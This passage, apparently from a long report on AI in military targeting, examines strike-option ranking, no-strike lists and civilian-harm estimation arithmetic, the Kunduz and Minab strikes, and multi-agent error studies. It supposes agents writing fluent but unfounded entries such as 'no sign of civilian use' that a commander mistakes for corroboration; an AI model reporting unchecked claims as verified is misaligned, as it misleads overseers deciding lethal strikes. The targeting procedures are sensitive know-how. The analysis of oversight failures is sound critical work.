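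The Air Force intends the software to rank options. A solicitation on the tender website BidNet Direct defines matching weapons as working out which units "can and may" achieve an effect and then ranking them. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the DASH-2 programs ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Either someone has to turn that intent into a way of scoring plans, as officers do when they enter target values into AFATDS, or a model has to interpret it.

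Ohlund has a good reason for wanting thousands of options that nobody reads. In the announcement of DASH-3, he gave the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for support. If the situation changes, the software can recommend another of its plans, while a crew that wrote only three might have to start again. The extra plans are useful only if the software ranks them well enough to recommend a suitable one.

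But ranking can push flawed plans to the top. Suppose the software gives higher scores to plans that use fewer aircraft and finish sooner. A plan that doesn't account for the cloud can send one aircraft with an infrared weapon, while a plan that does may need a second aircraft with radar. The flawed plan scores higher because it leaves out the cloud. Generating more plans makes it more likely that one will score well because of a flaw.

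Showing the commander three plans doesn't help if all three share the same flaw. If the software doesn't account for cloud and scores infrared weapons highly, the top three may be small variations on the same unworkable attack. A better shortlist would contain plans that differ in weapons, routes and assumptions, even if some scored slightly lower. Ordinary software could also remove plans that break a known rule about fuel, range or weather before the ranking.

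Commanders would also need to know which factors determine the ranking. DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the things battle managers consider when they choose a weapon, but the Air Force hasn't explained whether the tools' scores included it, or whether evaluators could call a plan "viable and tactically valid" without considering it. If the ranking leaves out that risk, a plan to drop a large bomb beside a block of flats could come first because it is quick and likely to work, while a slower plan with a smaller bomb might be fortieth, too far down the list for anyone to read.

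## Civilian-harm estimates and no-strike lists

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out US forces' standard procedures for keeping no-strike lists and estimating collateral damage. Software does well at the parts of both tasks that consist of looking up records and doing arithmetic, but other parts depend on knowing how people currently use a building and who is inside it.

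### How a place enters the no-strike list

The most sensitive protected places include hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, and dams whose collapse would flood civilian areas. A second category includes homes, markets, power stations and grain stores.

Military units, government agencies and allies can nominate a place for the no-strike list, and aid organisations can pass on details by phone or email. Analysts record the place's coordinates, outline and a code for its function in a national intelligence database. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees these records, checks them for errors such as two identification numbers for one building. The commander for the region approves the list. If a place is in danger, the command can add it before checking it.

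Staff can generate a first draft of a no-strike list by searching the database for a core set of codes, so a hospital miscoded as a warehouse won't appear. The list may also miss sites in small towns, because analysts without a target list or search area start with capitals and large cities and leave places with fewer than 20,000 people until last.

The restricted target list is separate from the no-strike list and holds valid military targets that forces may attack only within certain limits, such as a headquarters whose radio messages intelligence agencies want to keep reading. A place on the no-strike list isn't a valid target unless it loses its protection, as a school can when the enemy stores weapons in it.

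Normally, only the regional commander or a chosen representative can remove a site's no-strike protection. The Joint Chiefs allow exceptions when troops are taking fire from the site, or when intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent. After a year with no sign of a return to civilian use, commands should have the site's civilian record removed, which leaves only the military one. If the site was a school and later reopens, a search for schools will miss it unless an analyst has noticed the change.

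### Five levels of estimation

To estimate civilian harm, an analyst draws a circle around the target and looks for protected places inside it. The radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with the likely error in hitting the target. If the circle contains no protected places, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter limits on the weapon usually allow a smaller circle.

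| Level | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Could almost any conventional weapon be used without reaching a protected place? |
| 2 | Would it be enough to allow only guided weapons? |
| 3 | Would a particular warhead and fuse be enough? |
| 4 | Would it be enough if the bomb exploded underground or inside the target? |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties should the commander expect? |

At the first three levels, someone standing unprotected outside the circle has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. "Dual-use" targets, such as a power station that supplies both an army and a city, always go to level five, where the analyst uses this formula for each affected building:

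casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose a block of flats stands across the road from the brickworks in the lorry story. Its three floors each measure 60 by 40 feet, which makes 7,200 square feet, and half of that area lies inside the circle. The population table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and five by night. The casualty factor for people indoors is 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half of the radius, and 1 if any part reaches the inner half. The analyst rounds the total up.

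| Position of the flats | Estimate by day | Estimate by night |
|---|---|---|
| Outer half only | 2 | 5 |
| One corner in the inner half | 8 | 18 |

In the 2015 procedure, the rules for each operation set a casualty cutoff. With a cutoff of three, a daytime attack in the first row would not need higher approval. In the second row, both estimates exceed the cutoff, so the defense secretary or the president must decide unless they have delegated the decision. Moving the aim point a few metres towards the road could therefore change who has to approve the strike, even with no new information about the people in the flats.

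The cutoff came from an argument with lawyers. In October 2001 a military lawyer stopped a drone strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove that the four people near him weren't civilians. Peter Gersten, who ran the drone cell, told Defense Daily that Central Command then wanted numerical limits to settle such disputes in advance. Years later, whenever Gersten asked General Lloyd Austin for permission to exceed the limit, Austin told him to do what he thought best.

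Referring a strike decision to a higher commander evidently doesn't guarantee a second opinion. But Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs for expected civilian casualties led to better outcomes for civilians. The Pentagon dropped the cutoffs in 2018, calling them neither effective nor useful. The document recording this change is classified, so outsiders can't see when a risky strike must now go to a higher commander.

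### What software looks up and what people judge

The steps in the procedure differ in how much they depend on records that already exist.

| Step | Kind of work | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Which listed places are nearby | Lookup | Coordinates in the database |
| How far the weapon's effects reach | Lookup | Tables based on tests, combat observations and computer models |
| How many people a building usually holds | Lookup | Population tables for each type of building and time of day |
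| What people use the building for now | Judgement | Recent pictures, reports and local knowledge |
| Who is inside | Judgement | Observation of the place over time |
| Whether the estimate still fits the moment | Judgement | Anything that has changed since the analyst made it |

Software has helped with the lookups for years. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), authorised two programs for estimating harm. By 2015 staff could also search the database automatically for protected places and display them on their command-system maps. A later program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, automates more of the estimate.

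An agent could use such programs through tool calls, as the one in the lorry story did when it ran the estimate for two bombs. Evidence that real agents do this is harder to find. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) discusses the language models in Maven but doesn't describe one estimating casualties. The agents that Stanley mentioned to Congress give legal guidance, which is a related but different job.

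A language model could also write answers for the judgement steps, such as "no sign of civilian use". In a finished target package, that answer might look as reliable as a distance taken from the database, even if the model based it on a single picture of a closed gate.

The lookups can also be wrong. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures. He also said the military rarely compares predicted deaths with actual ones, partly because it stopped investigating on the ground in Afghanistan in 2015. The Pentagon replied that it was generally impractical to measure how much one tool reduces casualties. Larry Lewis, a researcher who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed, saying the gaps between predicted and actual harm made such measurements necessary. Without them, faster software will mainly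 produce more estimates of unknown accuracy.

A strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how much an estimate can miss. US forces dropped a guided bomb on two snipers in a building, and the blast set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, killing more than 100 civilians. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were inside. The 2015 estimation method doesn't account for secondary explosions, and analysts using it count only people they know or can predict are there.

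### When the target has the wrong label

The procedure assumes that someone has already identified the target correctly. The estimator must confirm that this has happened, but in 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the procedure's first question to make clear that identification is mainly other people's job. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the separate 230-page manual that sets the standards for that job. Yet the Joint Chiefs acknowledge in a footnote to the estimation rules that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

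Suppose a family lives in the brickworks' old office. The worksheet counts people in protected buildings nearby, but it counts people inside the target only if the target is dual-use or intelligence suggests that the enemy is using human shields. If analysts have labelled the brickworks as purely military, the family adds nothing to the estimate, and software could do every sum correctly and still report a low risk.

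The office would also pass the no-strike check, because nobody has listed it as a home. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* applies the same reasoning to the school in Minab, where officers who believed it was an unoccupied military building could have expected little civilian harm.

One rule could expose such a mistake. Commands should base the estimate on images less than 90 days old, or up to 180 days old if nothing seems to have changed. But a new image helps only if someone studies the target as well as its surroundings. The Joint Chiefs add that the rule doesn't require analysts to update the database, so a target package can contain a recent image and an old label.

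### An estimate is not a judgement of proportionality

The law of war prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander has to weigh the two, but a civilian-harm estimate covers only the harm. A strike expected to kill two civilians could be unlawful if the target is an empty lorry, while one expected to kill fifteen could be lawful if it stops a missile attack on a city.

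The wording of the Joint Chiefs' procedure makes it easy to confuse whether the harm is "excessive" with whether a higher commander must decide. The last of the five basic questions covers both, but when it is repeated at level five it covers only the higher commander. "Low" can also mislead, because at level five it means that the estimate doesn't exceed the cutoff. With the cutoff of 30 deaths that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, an estimate of 29 would count as low.

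The Joint Chiefs warn that a civilian-harm estimate is never a precise casualty count and should not be the sole reason for delaying a strike on a lawful target. A commander reading a target package may see neither warning. If an agent writes "Civilian harm: low. Proportionality: satisfied", the proportionality claim is justified only if someone has weighed the expected harm against the strike's expected military advantage. The package should state that advantage and name the person who made the comparison.

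### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship fired for half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that was on the no-strike list. Doctors Without Borders (2016), the charity that ran the hospital, put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the military's investigation. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that they found the gunship took off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent, and that one of its communications systems failed on the way. According to the Portland Press Herald, General Votel, then head of Central Command, said the crew had no access to the no-strike list because the short-notice launch left no time to load it.

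Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a Taliban-held building about 400 metres from the hospital. According to the investigation, quoted by KPBS (2016), they gave the right coordinates and the American ground team passed these to the gunship. After a missile was fired at the gunship, its crew searched for the building and settled on the hospital instead.

*Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) describes the crew circling for more than an hour and repeatedly asking the ground team to confirm the target. The crew could see the building but didn't know what it was. The controller on the ground knew which building the Afghans meant, but couldn't see the target and didn't know which building the crew was looking at. According to Bangor Daily News' *Pentagon strike on hospital in Afghanistan not a war crime* (2016), the firing stopped only after the ground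 commander learned that the target was the hospital.

Whether an automatic check would have prevented the attack depends on which coordinates it used.

| Automatic check | Likely result at Kunduz |
|---|---|
| Compare the requested coordinates with the list before take-off | No match, because they belonged to the Taliban-held building |
| Compare the guns' aim point with a copy of the list on board | A match with the hospital, if the aircraft measured the aim point accurately |
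| Compare the aim point with the list at headquarters | A match, if the coordinates got through and the answer came back in time |

Checking the aim point against the no-strike list would have been much more useful than checking the original request. The request is the easiest to check automatically, but the crew made the error later, so that check would probably have missed it. The military now requires crews to load the list before take-off, so they can check the aim point even without a radio link, although the copy on board can still go out of date during a long flight.

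An automatic casualty estimate might never have run. The 2015 edition, published two months after the strike, doesn't require one for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, the largest calibre the gunship fired. The no-strike check has no exemption for these guns.

Even a match might not have stopped the crew, because a hospital can lose its protection. The crew could have asked whether the Taliban were using the building, and the ground team, thinking of the other building, could have said yes. An alert that named the hospital would have been more likely to expose the confusion than one that read only "protected site".

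### Universal checks and the green tick

Software could check every target against the latest no-strike list when someone nominates it, when the commander approves it and just before a weapon is fired. This would help most with urgent targets, for which a ground controller or aircrew often makes a quick spoken estimate of civilian harm, which the Joint Chiefs call a "degraded mode". Agents could also search public maps and school websites for places missing from the list, starting with the small towns that analysts leave until last. This help would be welcome because the Pentagon, Crootof reports, has cut the posts it created to reduce civilian harm.

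Woodcock and Dorsey argue that friction gives people room to verify, doubt and assess the law, and that as AI speeds up the process, it increasingly leaves them to ratify its output. Kunduz supports part of their argument. The crew's doubts were the best safeguard on the aircraft, and they might have stopped asking questions sooner if a check had approved the requested coordinates.

A tick beside a no-strike check can mean that nothing protected is there, that nobody has listed the place, or that someone has entered the wrong code or coordinates. A more informative display might read: "No listed place within 300 metres. List updated today. Latest picture 71 days old. Nobody has confirmed the building's current use." The commander could then ask what the building is used for now.

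If software warns officers about every protected place near a target, they will learn to click past the warnings. Homes, shops and restaurants are all protected, so almost any target in a city has a protected place nearby. The software could instead list nearby places for the casualty estimate without a warning, and block the weapon only when the aim point falls inside a listed building. Such blocks should be rare enough for people to take seriously. Troops under fire would need a quick way to lift a block, but in other cases a named commander could be required to state what the place is and why it has lost its protection.

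## The Minab school strike

A block on striking listed buildings protects only the buildings on the list. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The crew at Kunduz had attacked a building that nobody had asked them to hit, but by most accounts the missiles at Minab hit their intended target, which the planners thought was part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

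### The morning of 28 February

The Associated Press (AP, 2026) reconstructed the day from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and staff at the school phoned parents and asked them to pick up their children early. One father drove off with his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. At least five buildings in the compound were hit, though AP couldn't verify how many weapons hit the school.

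President Trump first blamed Iran, and in late June he still said "I don't think it was us." Strong evidence contradicts him. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that footage showed a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that the US military's early damage assessments, finished within a week, also pointed to an American strike.

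Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. AP reports that Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, spent months matching names and ages to public records. This makes its figure the easiest for outsiders to check. Crust News gives the Minab prosecutor's final count, and YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives a UN fact-finding mission's count. Femena's *The children of Minab Report* (2026) gives an earlier count from a non-governmental organisation.

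| Who counted | Dead | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child |
| UN fact-finding mission | At least 156 | Mostly children |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name, including 123 children |
| Femena | 168 | 110 students |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

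The last row may be a mistake, because AP reports that state media gave 168 as the total number of dead. The prosecutor and Airwars worked separately and differ by one at the low end, so a figure close to 157 seems safest.

### A school on record as a naval site

The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show both in one compound, and pictures from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September 2026 account of the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. According to that account, the walls were finished by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground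 markings.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool was not linked to the official database US forces use to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. A US official told AP that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

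The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. In 2020, GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and some target data that US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Given these problems, the Minab entry was not unusual.

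The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If both that report and Bloomberg's description of the 2018 picture are right, the imagery probably already showed a school. A newer picture would not necessarily have helped, because someone who opens a picture already labelled as a naval facility may see a wall and a yard and not look more closely.

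Public accounts don't show whether the staff failed to follow the rule that civilian-harm estimates need recent images, or had such images and used them only to study the target's surroundings.

### The reviews before the launch

Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the normal targeting process. According to former military leaders, the compound would have been a deliberate target from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised. Reviewers would have gone over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something looked odd, they could have asked for software to compare new and old pictures in detail. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone requested this for Minab.

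Central Command could also have asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, though vetting is optional. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. The command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Vetting would have exposed the mistake only if the vetters had looked beyond the official entry, for example at the tool that held the 2019 note.

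Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab. The sources thought this had contributed directly to the strike. How bad it was to ignore the alerts depends partly on how many there were, which isn't public. Ignoring them would have been reckless if the platform had marked only five targets as old, but with five hundred, the staff may have had no way to clear them before the deadline they had been given. In that case, the more important decision was the choice of deadline. The New Arab reports that analysts were unable to update all the information in time.

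The strike then went ahead on a day when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or one about every minute and a half.

### Human error, haste and Maven

Officials at first played down the role of technology, telling The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime. Albergotti's sources agreed a week later, blaming the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite images to build target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more material than people can. A simple internet search could have prevented the strike, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

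Albergotti wrote that officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in the imagery, but later reporting showed that at least one analyst had recognised them seven years before the strike. The observation ended up in a separate tool and didn't get into the record that other people used. Software that is better at spotting playgrounds wouldn't fix that if its findings were also kept in a separate tool.

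Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that the command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, so much that in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Crootof blames the Pentagon's whole process for choosing targets and thinks blaming AI would be a mistake. In her view, bad data probably led to the strike, and AI spreads the effects of bad data with unprecedented speed.

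Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in the internal investigation, say haste and staff cuts played a larger part. As Erfan summarises their account, an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February left far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. With Maven, staff did in minutes what had once taken hours. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, did not review the Minab site.

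Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts also stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists, which staff knew were out of date. ProPublica reports that Bryant lost his job in the cuts, so he has a reason to be critical, but he knew the lists first-hand.

With the missing staff, a full team could have checked every target in roughly three long days. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each. At 15 minutes per target, enough to search a public map and look at a recent picture, that is 25 hours of work per person. One person would have needed 250 hours. A full team might still have missed the school, even with these checks.

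The wrong label dated from years before anyone ordered the assault, so haste can't explain the original error. Haste may explain why staff didn't catch it in the final days, their last chance to question it. A US official similarly told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The choice between the two explanations mainly affects who is to blame. If the neglected database matters most, several administrations share responsibility, whereas the current administration made the staff cuts and set the timetable.

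Maven's role is less clear. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, in which case staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

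After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and is meant to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan treats this as repairing the gap that investigators described. The addition doesn't prove that the old software malfunctioned, since a company may add a feature because its customer now wants it. No test results are public, so it is unclear how often the new function catches a wrong entry.

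Bloomberg's account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's, in which the target-development platform gave warnings. The sources may have been describing different programs, or the platform may have warned that an entry was old while staff were waiting for Maven to flag that this entry contradicted other evidence. A general warning about age is much easier to dismiss than a specific one such as "an analyst reported in 2019 that this is a school."

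### The unreleased investigation

CNN reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The command then held them, and only a handful of officers could read the interviews with people involved in the strike. Officers still planning strikes on Iran therefore could not learn from the investigation. By early July, the Pentagon had still not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage, while another source said that both could have gone ahead at once.

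In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. According to Crust News, the mission considered the school clearly identifiable and the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department said it didn't consider the UN report credible.

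In mid-October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the investigation would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report doesn't appear to have come out by early December. Until it does, the claim that investigators blamed an overreliance on AI comes from unnamed officials, and outsiders can't check what the investigators meant by "overreliance".

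### Who decided what

No public evidence shows that a language-model agent chose the school as a target. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts conflict unless "suggested" means the model highlighted entries on an existing list. Even if The Decoder is right, nobody has linked Claude to the school. Agent Network, which Hegseth ordered in January, was still in development when the Pentagon presented it in June.

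| Decision | Who seems to have made it at Minab |
|---|---|
| What to look for | Planners who built up the target list over many years |
| Where to look | Analysts; no public account mentions a fresh look at the school just before the strike |
| What the thing is | Analysts who recorded a naval site years earlier |
| What to use against it | Planners who assigned Tomahawks, perhaps from options in Maven |
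| Whether to strike | A commander, on a day with more than 1,000 targets |

People probably made most or all of these decisions, but they identified the site long before they made the others. A database entry, much like a target weight in AFATDS, stays in force until somebody changes it. The commander who approved the strike had a person's judgement to rely on, but it was about the site before the walls went up.

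### Why later checks left the label in place

The targeting cycle has several points at which someone could have stopped the strike, but as far as public accounts show, each depended on the same incorrect record.

| Check | What staff compare | How a school labelled as a naval site can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and legal review | The target file with the commander's guidance and the law | A naval base is a lawful target |
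| No-strike list | The target's coordinates with those of listed places | Nobody has listed the building as a school |
| Civilian-harm estimate | The weapon's reach with protected places nearby | The estimate doesn't normally count people inside a purely military target |
| Final review | The file with whatever newer information reviewers have | Without newer information, they have little reason to doubt it |

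This is a common-source error, a mistake that passes several checks because all of them rely on the same record. Staff use the Defense Intelligence Agency's records both to find targets and to draft no-strike lists, so the wrong entry made the building look like a target and helped keep it off the no-strike list.

The correct information was not hard to find once the organisation had a reason to doubt the label. It had missed the school for years, but one of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, adding that "it was obviously old info".

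A hypothetical example shows how much the source of a check matters. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 targets on a list are wrong, and the staff runs three checks, each of which catches 70 per cent of wrong targets.

| How the checks are related | Calculation | Wrong targets left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.27 |
| They fail together, on the same difficult cases | 10 × 0.3 | 3 |
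| They only read the original record | 10 × 1 | 10 |

With independent checks, at least one wrong target would get through in about a quarter of such campaigns. If the same three targets get past every check, the second and third checks catch no more errors. The last row is the worst case, and the 70 per cent figure no longer applies there. A reviewer may be good at catching a mistyped coordinate or an unsuitable weapon, but can't catch a wrong label by comparing it with itself.

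A commander who sees only that three checks were completed can't tell which row applies. A fourth check against the same record would still leave 10 wrong targets. Replacing one of the three with a search of another source, such as a directory of schools, would leave 3 if that search caught 70 per cent of the wrong targets. The real share of wrong entries in the Iran target list is unknown.

### What an agent could have found

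Agents could provide that other source. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hope for better-connected databases and automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any mismatch. An agent given the Minab entry could detect that nobody had verified it for years, search other intelligence tools for the coordinates, find the 2019 note, look up the site on a public map, and compare old and new images of it. It could do the same for every target on the list overnight.

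The number of false alarms would probably be manageable. Suppose the agent flags 70 per cent of the 10 wrong targets and 5 per cent of the 990 correct ones. The staff would receive about 57 flags, 7 of them for wrong targets. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 19 hours of work, which four people could finish in a day.

But an agent can search only the systems connected to it. The analyst's note was in a system with no link to the official database, so an agent attached to that database might not have had access to the note either. The long delay to MARS suggests that these systems are hard to join for reasons a language model doesn't remove, such as old formats, security rules and agencies that own their own data.

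The agent would also have to interpret what it found. According to AP, the school was one of more than 30 with the same name that served families close to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base next door, and others came from the town. A search could therefore turn up pages connecting the school with the Guard. An agent that started from the label "Guard facility" might treat those pages as confirmation, although the children were civilians whoever their parents were.

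An agent's flag helps only if someone acts on it. If CNN's sources are right, people ignored the alerts they already had, and they could ignore an agent's too. A stricter design would hold back any target with contradictory evidence until a named person had resolved the contradiction. But in a database where many entries are ten years old, holding back every old entry might stop most of an opening night's strikes, and a commander with a deadline would soon ask for a way to switch the rule off.

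### What an agent could have passed on

An agent built to prepare strikes quickly could have made the same mistake harder to notice. If it starts from the official entry, it has "naval facility" in its memory from the first step. It can then look up accurate coordinates, find no match on the no-strike list, choose a missile, calculate little civilian harm and rank the target by its military importance, and each of these steps can be correct given that label.

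A hurried officer might leave the box for the building's current use empty, and a reviewer might question the gap. An agent is more likely to fill the box with a fluent sentence drawn from the same entry as the package's other statements about the building. The finished package would then contain half a dozen statements that agree because they share a source, and the commander might mistake their agreement for corroboration. A line at the top of the package could warn the commander of this, such as "Six statements about this building, one source, last verified before 2016."

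Such a line would have to count original observations. If three databases have copied an entry from MIDB, an agent that searches all three finds three records but only one source. Linking more databases makes it more common to mistake copies for separate sources, unless each record shows where its information first came from.

### How errors spread among several agents

Larger systems divide the work among several agents, which might check one another or might pass mistakes along. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured this by comparing single agents with four kinds of team. It covered 260 combinations of model, team and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, office work and programming. All arrangements had the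 same tools and the same limit on the total text their agents could write.

In the "independent" teams, agents worked alone and a program simply joined their answers. In the "centralised" teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and cross-checked the results. Agents in the "decentralised" teams debated one another, and the "hybrid" teams had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

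| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate compared with one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 measures how much extra work came from failures of coordination, estimated from the text the agents produced while working. It doesn't mean that independent teams made seventeen times as many mistakes. The third column, which follows from the average completion rates, is closer to what a commander would care about. By that measure, independent agents failed about 18 per cent more often than a single agent, and the other teams did about as well as one agent. Kim and colleagues put the rise in failed tasks at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times. After they allowed for other features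 of the teams, such as their efficiency, the amplification factor by itself didn't significantly predict performance.

The researchers also counted "context omissions", in which an agent failed to use a fact that had come up earlier. The rate was 16 to 25 per cent in the baseline, 24 per cent with independent agents and 8 per cent with an orchestrator. An orchestrator might therefore have prevented the omission of the 2019 note if one agent had found it and another had been about to ignore it, but it couldn't have helped if no agent had opened the tool that held the note.

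Cross-checking also relies on finding contradictions. In the study, the median rate of contradiction between agents was 2.3 per cent in successful runs and 8.1 per cent in failed ones, so agreement was a fairly good sign of success on those tasks. But agents that all started from the naval label would also agree, and an orchestrator that had learned to treat agreement as a sign of success would pass the target with confidence.

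The study used models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that newer ones have since surpassed, and none of its tasks involved targeting. The results varied widely with the type of work. Centralised teams did 81 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where each agent could research a separate part of the question. They did 50 per cent worse at a planning task in which each step depended on the one before. Building a target package involves both kinds of work, since several agents can search for evidence at once, but the choice of weapon and the harm estimate depend on the target's identification.

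*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) later tries to derive the pattern mathematically. It considers n agents that each get their part of a job wrong with probability p. If nobody checks them and one wrong part spoils the whole, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times the failure rate of one agent. If an orchestrator catches a share d of the errors, p falls to p × (1 − d). With five agents and a 2 per cent error rate, an unchecked job fails about 10 per cent of the time, like the five-step drone order. An orchestrator that catches 70 per cent of errors would cut this to about 3 per cent.

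The paper compares its theorem with Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4, but those figures can't be measuring the quantity the theorem bounds. Under the theorem, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent, and the teams behind the main results had no more than about four agents. The theorem is mathematically sound under its assumptions but adds no new measurement.

One of those assumptions is that the agents' errors are independent, but a wrong entry in a shared database could mislead all five at once. The orchestrator's 70 per cent could then fall to zero, because the agents' answers would match both one another and the record. Designers could restore some independence by withholding the label from one agent and having it identify the place from the coordinates, a current picture and public sources. If that agent answered "elementary school" while the others answered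 "naval facility", the orchestrator could detect the contradiction.

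## What happens to operators who stop doing the work

When one agent identifies a site as a school and the others identify it as a naval facility, someone has to find out which is right. That person may have spent the past year approving identifications without making any. Researchers have studied operators in this position since at least the 1970s, often in aviation and process control. They describe an out-of-the-loop loss, in which people who monitor work they used to do lose some of their grasp of it and have trouble taking over when the automation fails.

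### Situation awareness

Endsley, an engineer who has worked on the problem for decades, calls that grasp situation awareness and divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An analyst watching the brickworks reaches the first level when she sees a covered lorry and some long crates. She reaches the second if she can tell whether the crates hold rockets, and the third if she knows where the lorry will probably go next. A commander can look at everything in a target package and still be at the first level, seeing what is there without understanding what it means.

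In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, an older kind of AI program, and varied how much control participants kept over the decisions. After the expert system failed, poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. People seem to take in less when they watch a decision than when they make it, and Endsley and Kiris thought this shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

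### Eighteen experiments and some doubts

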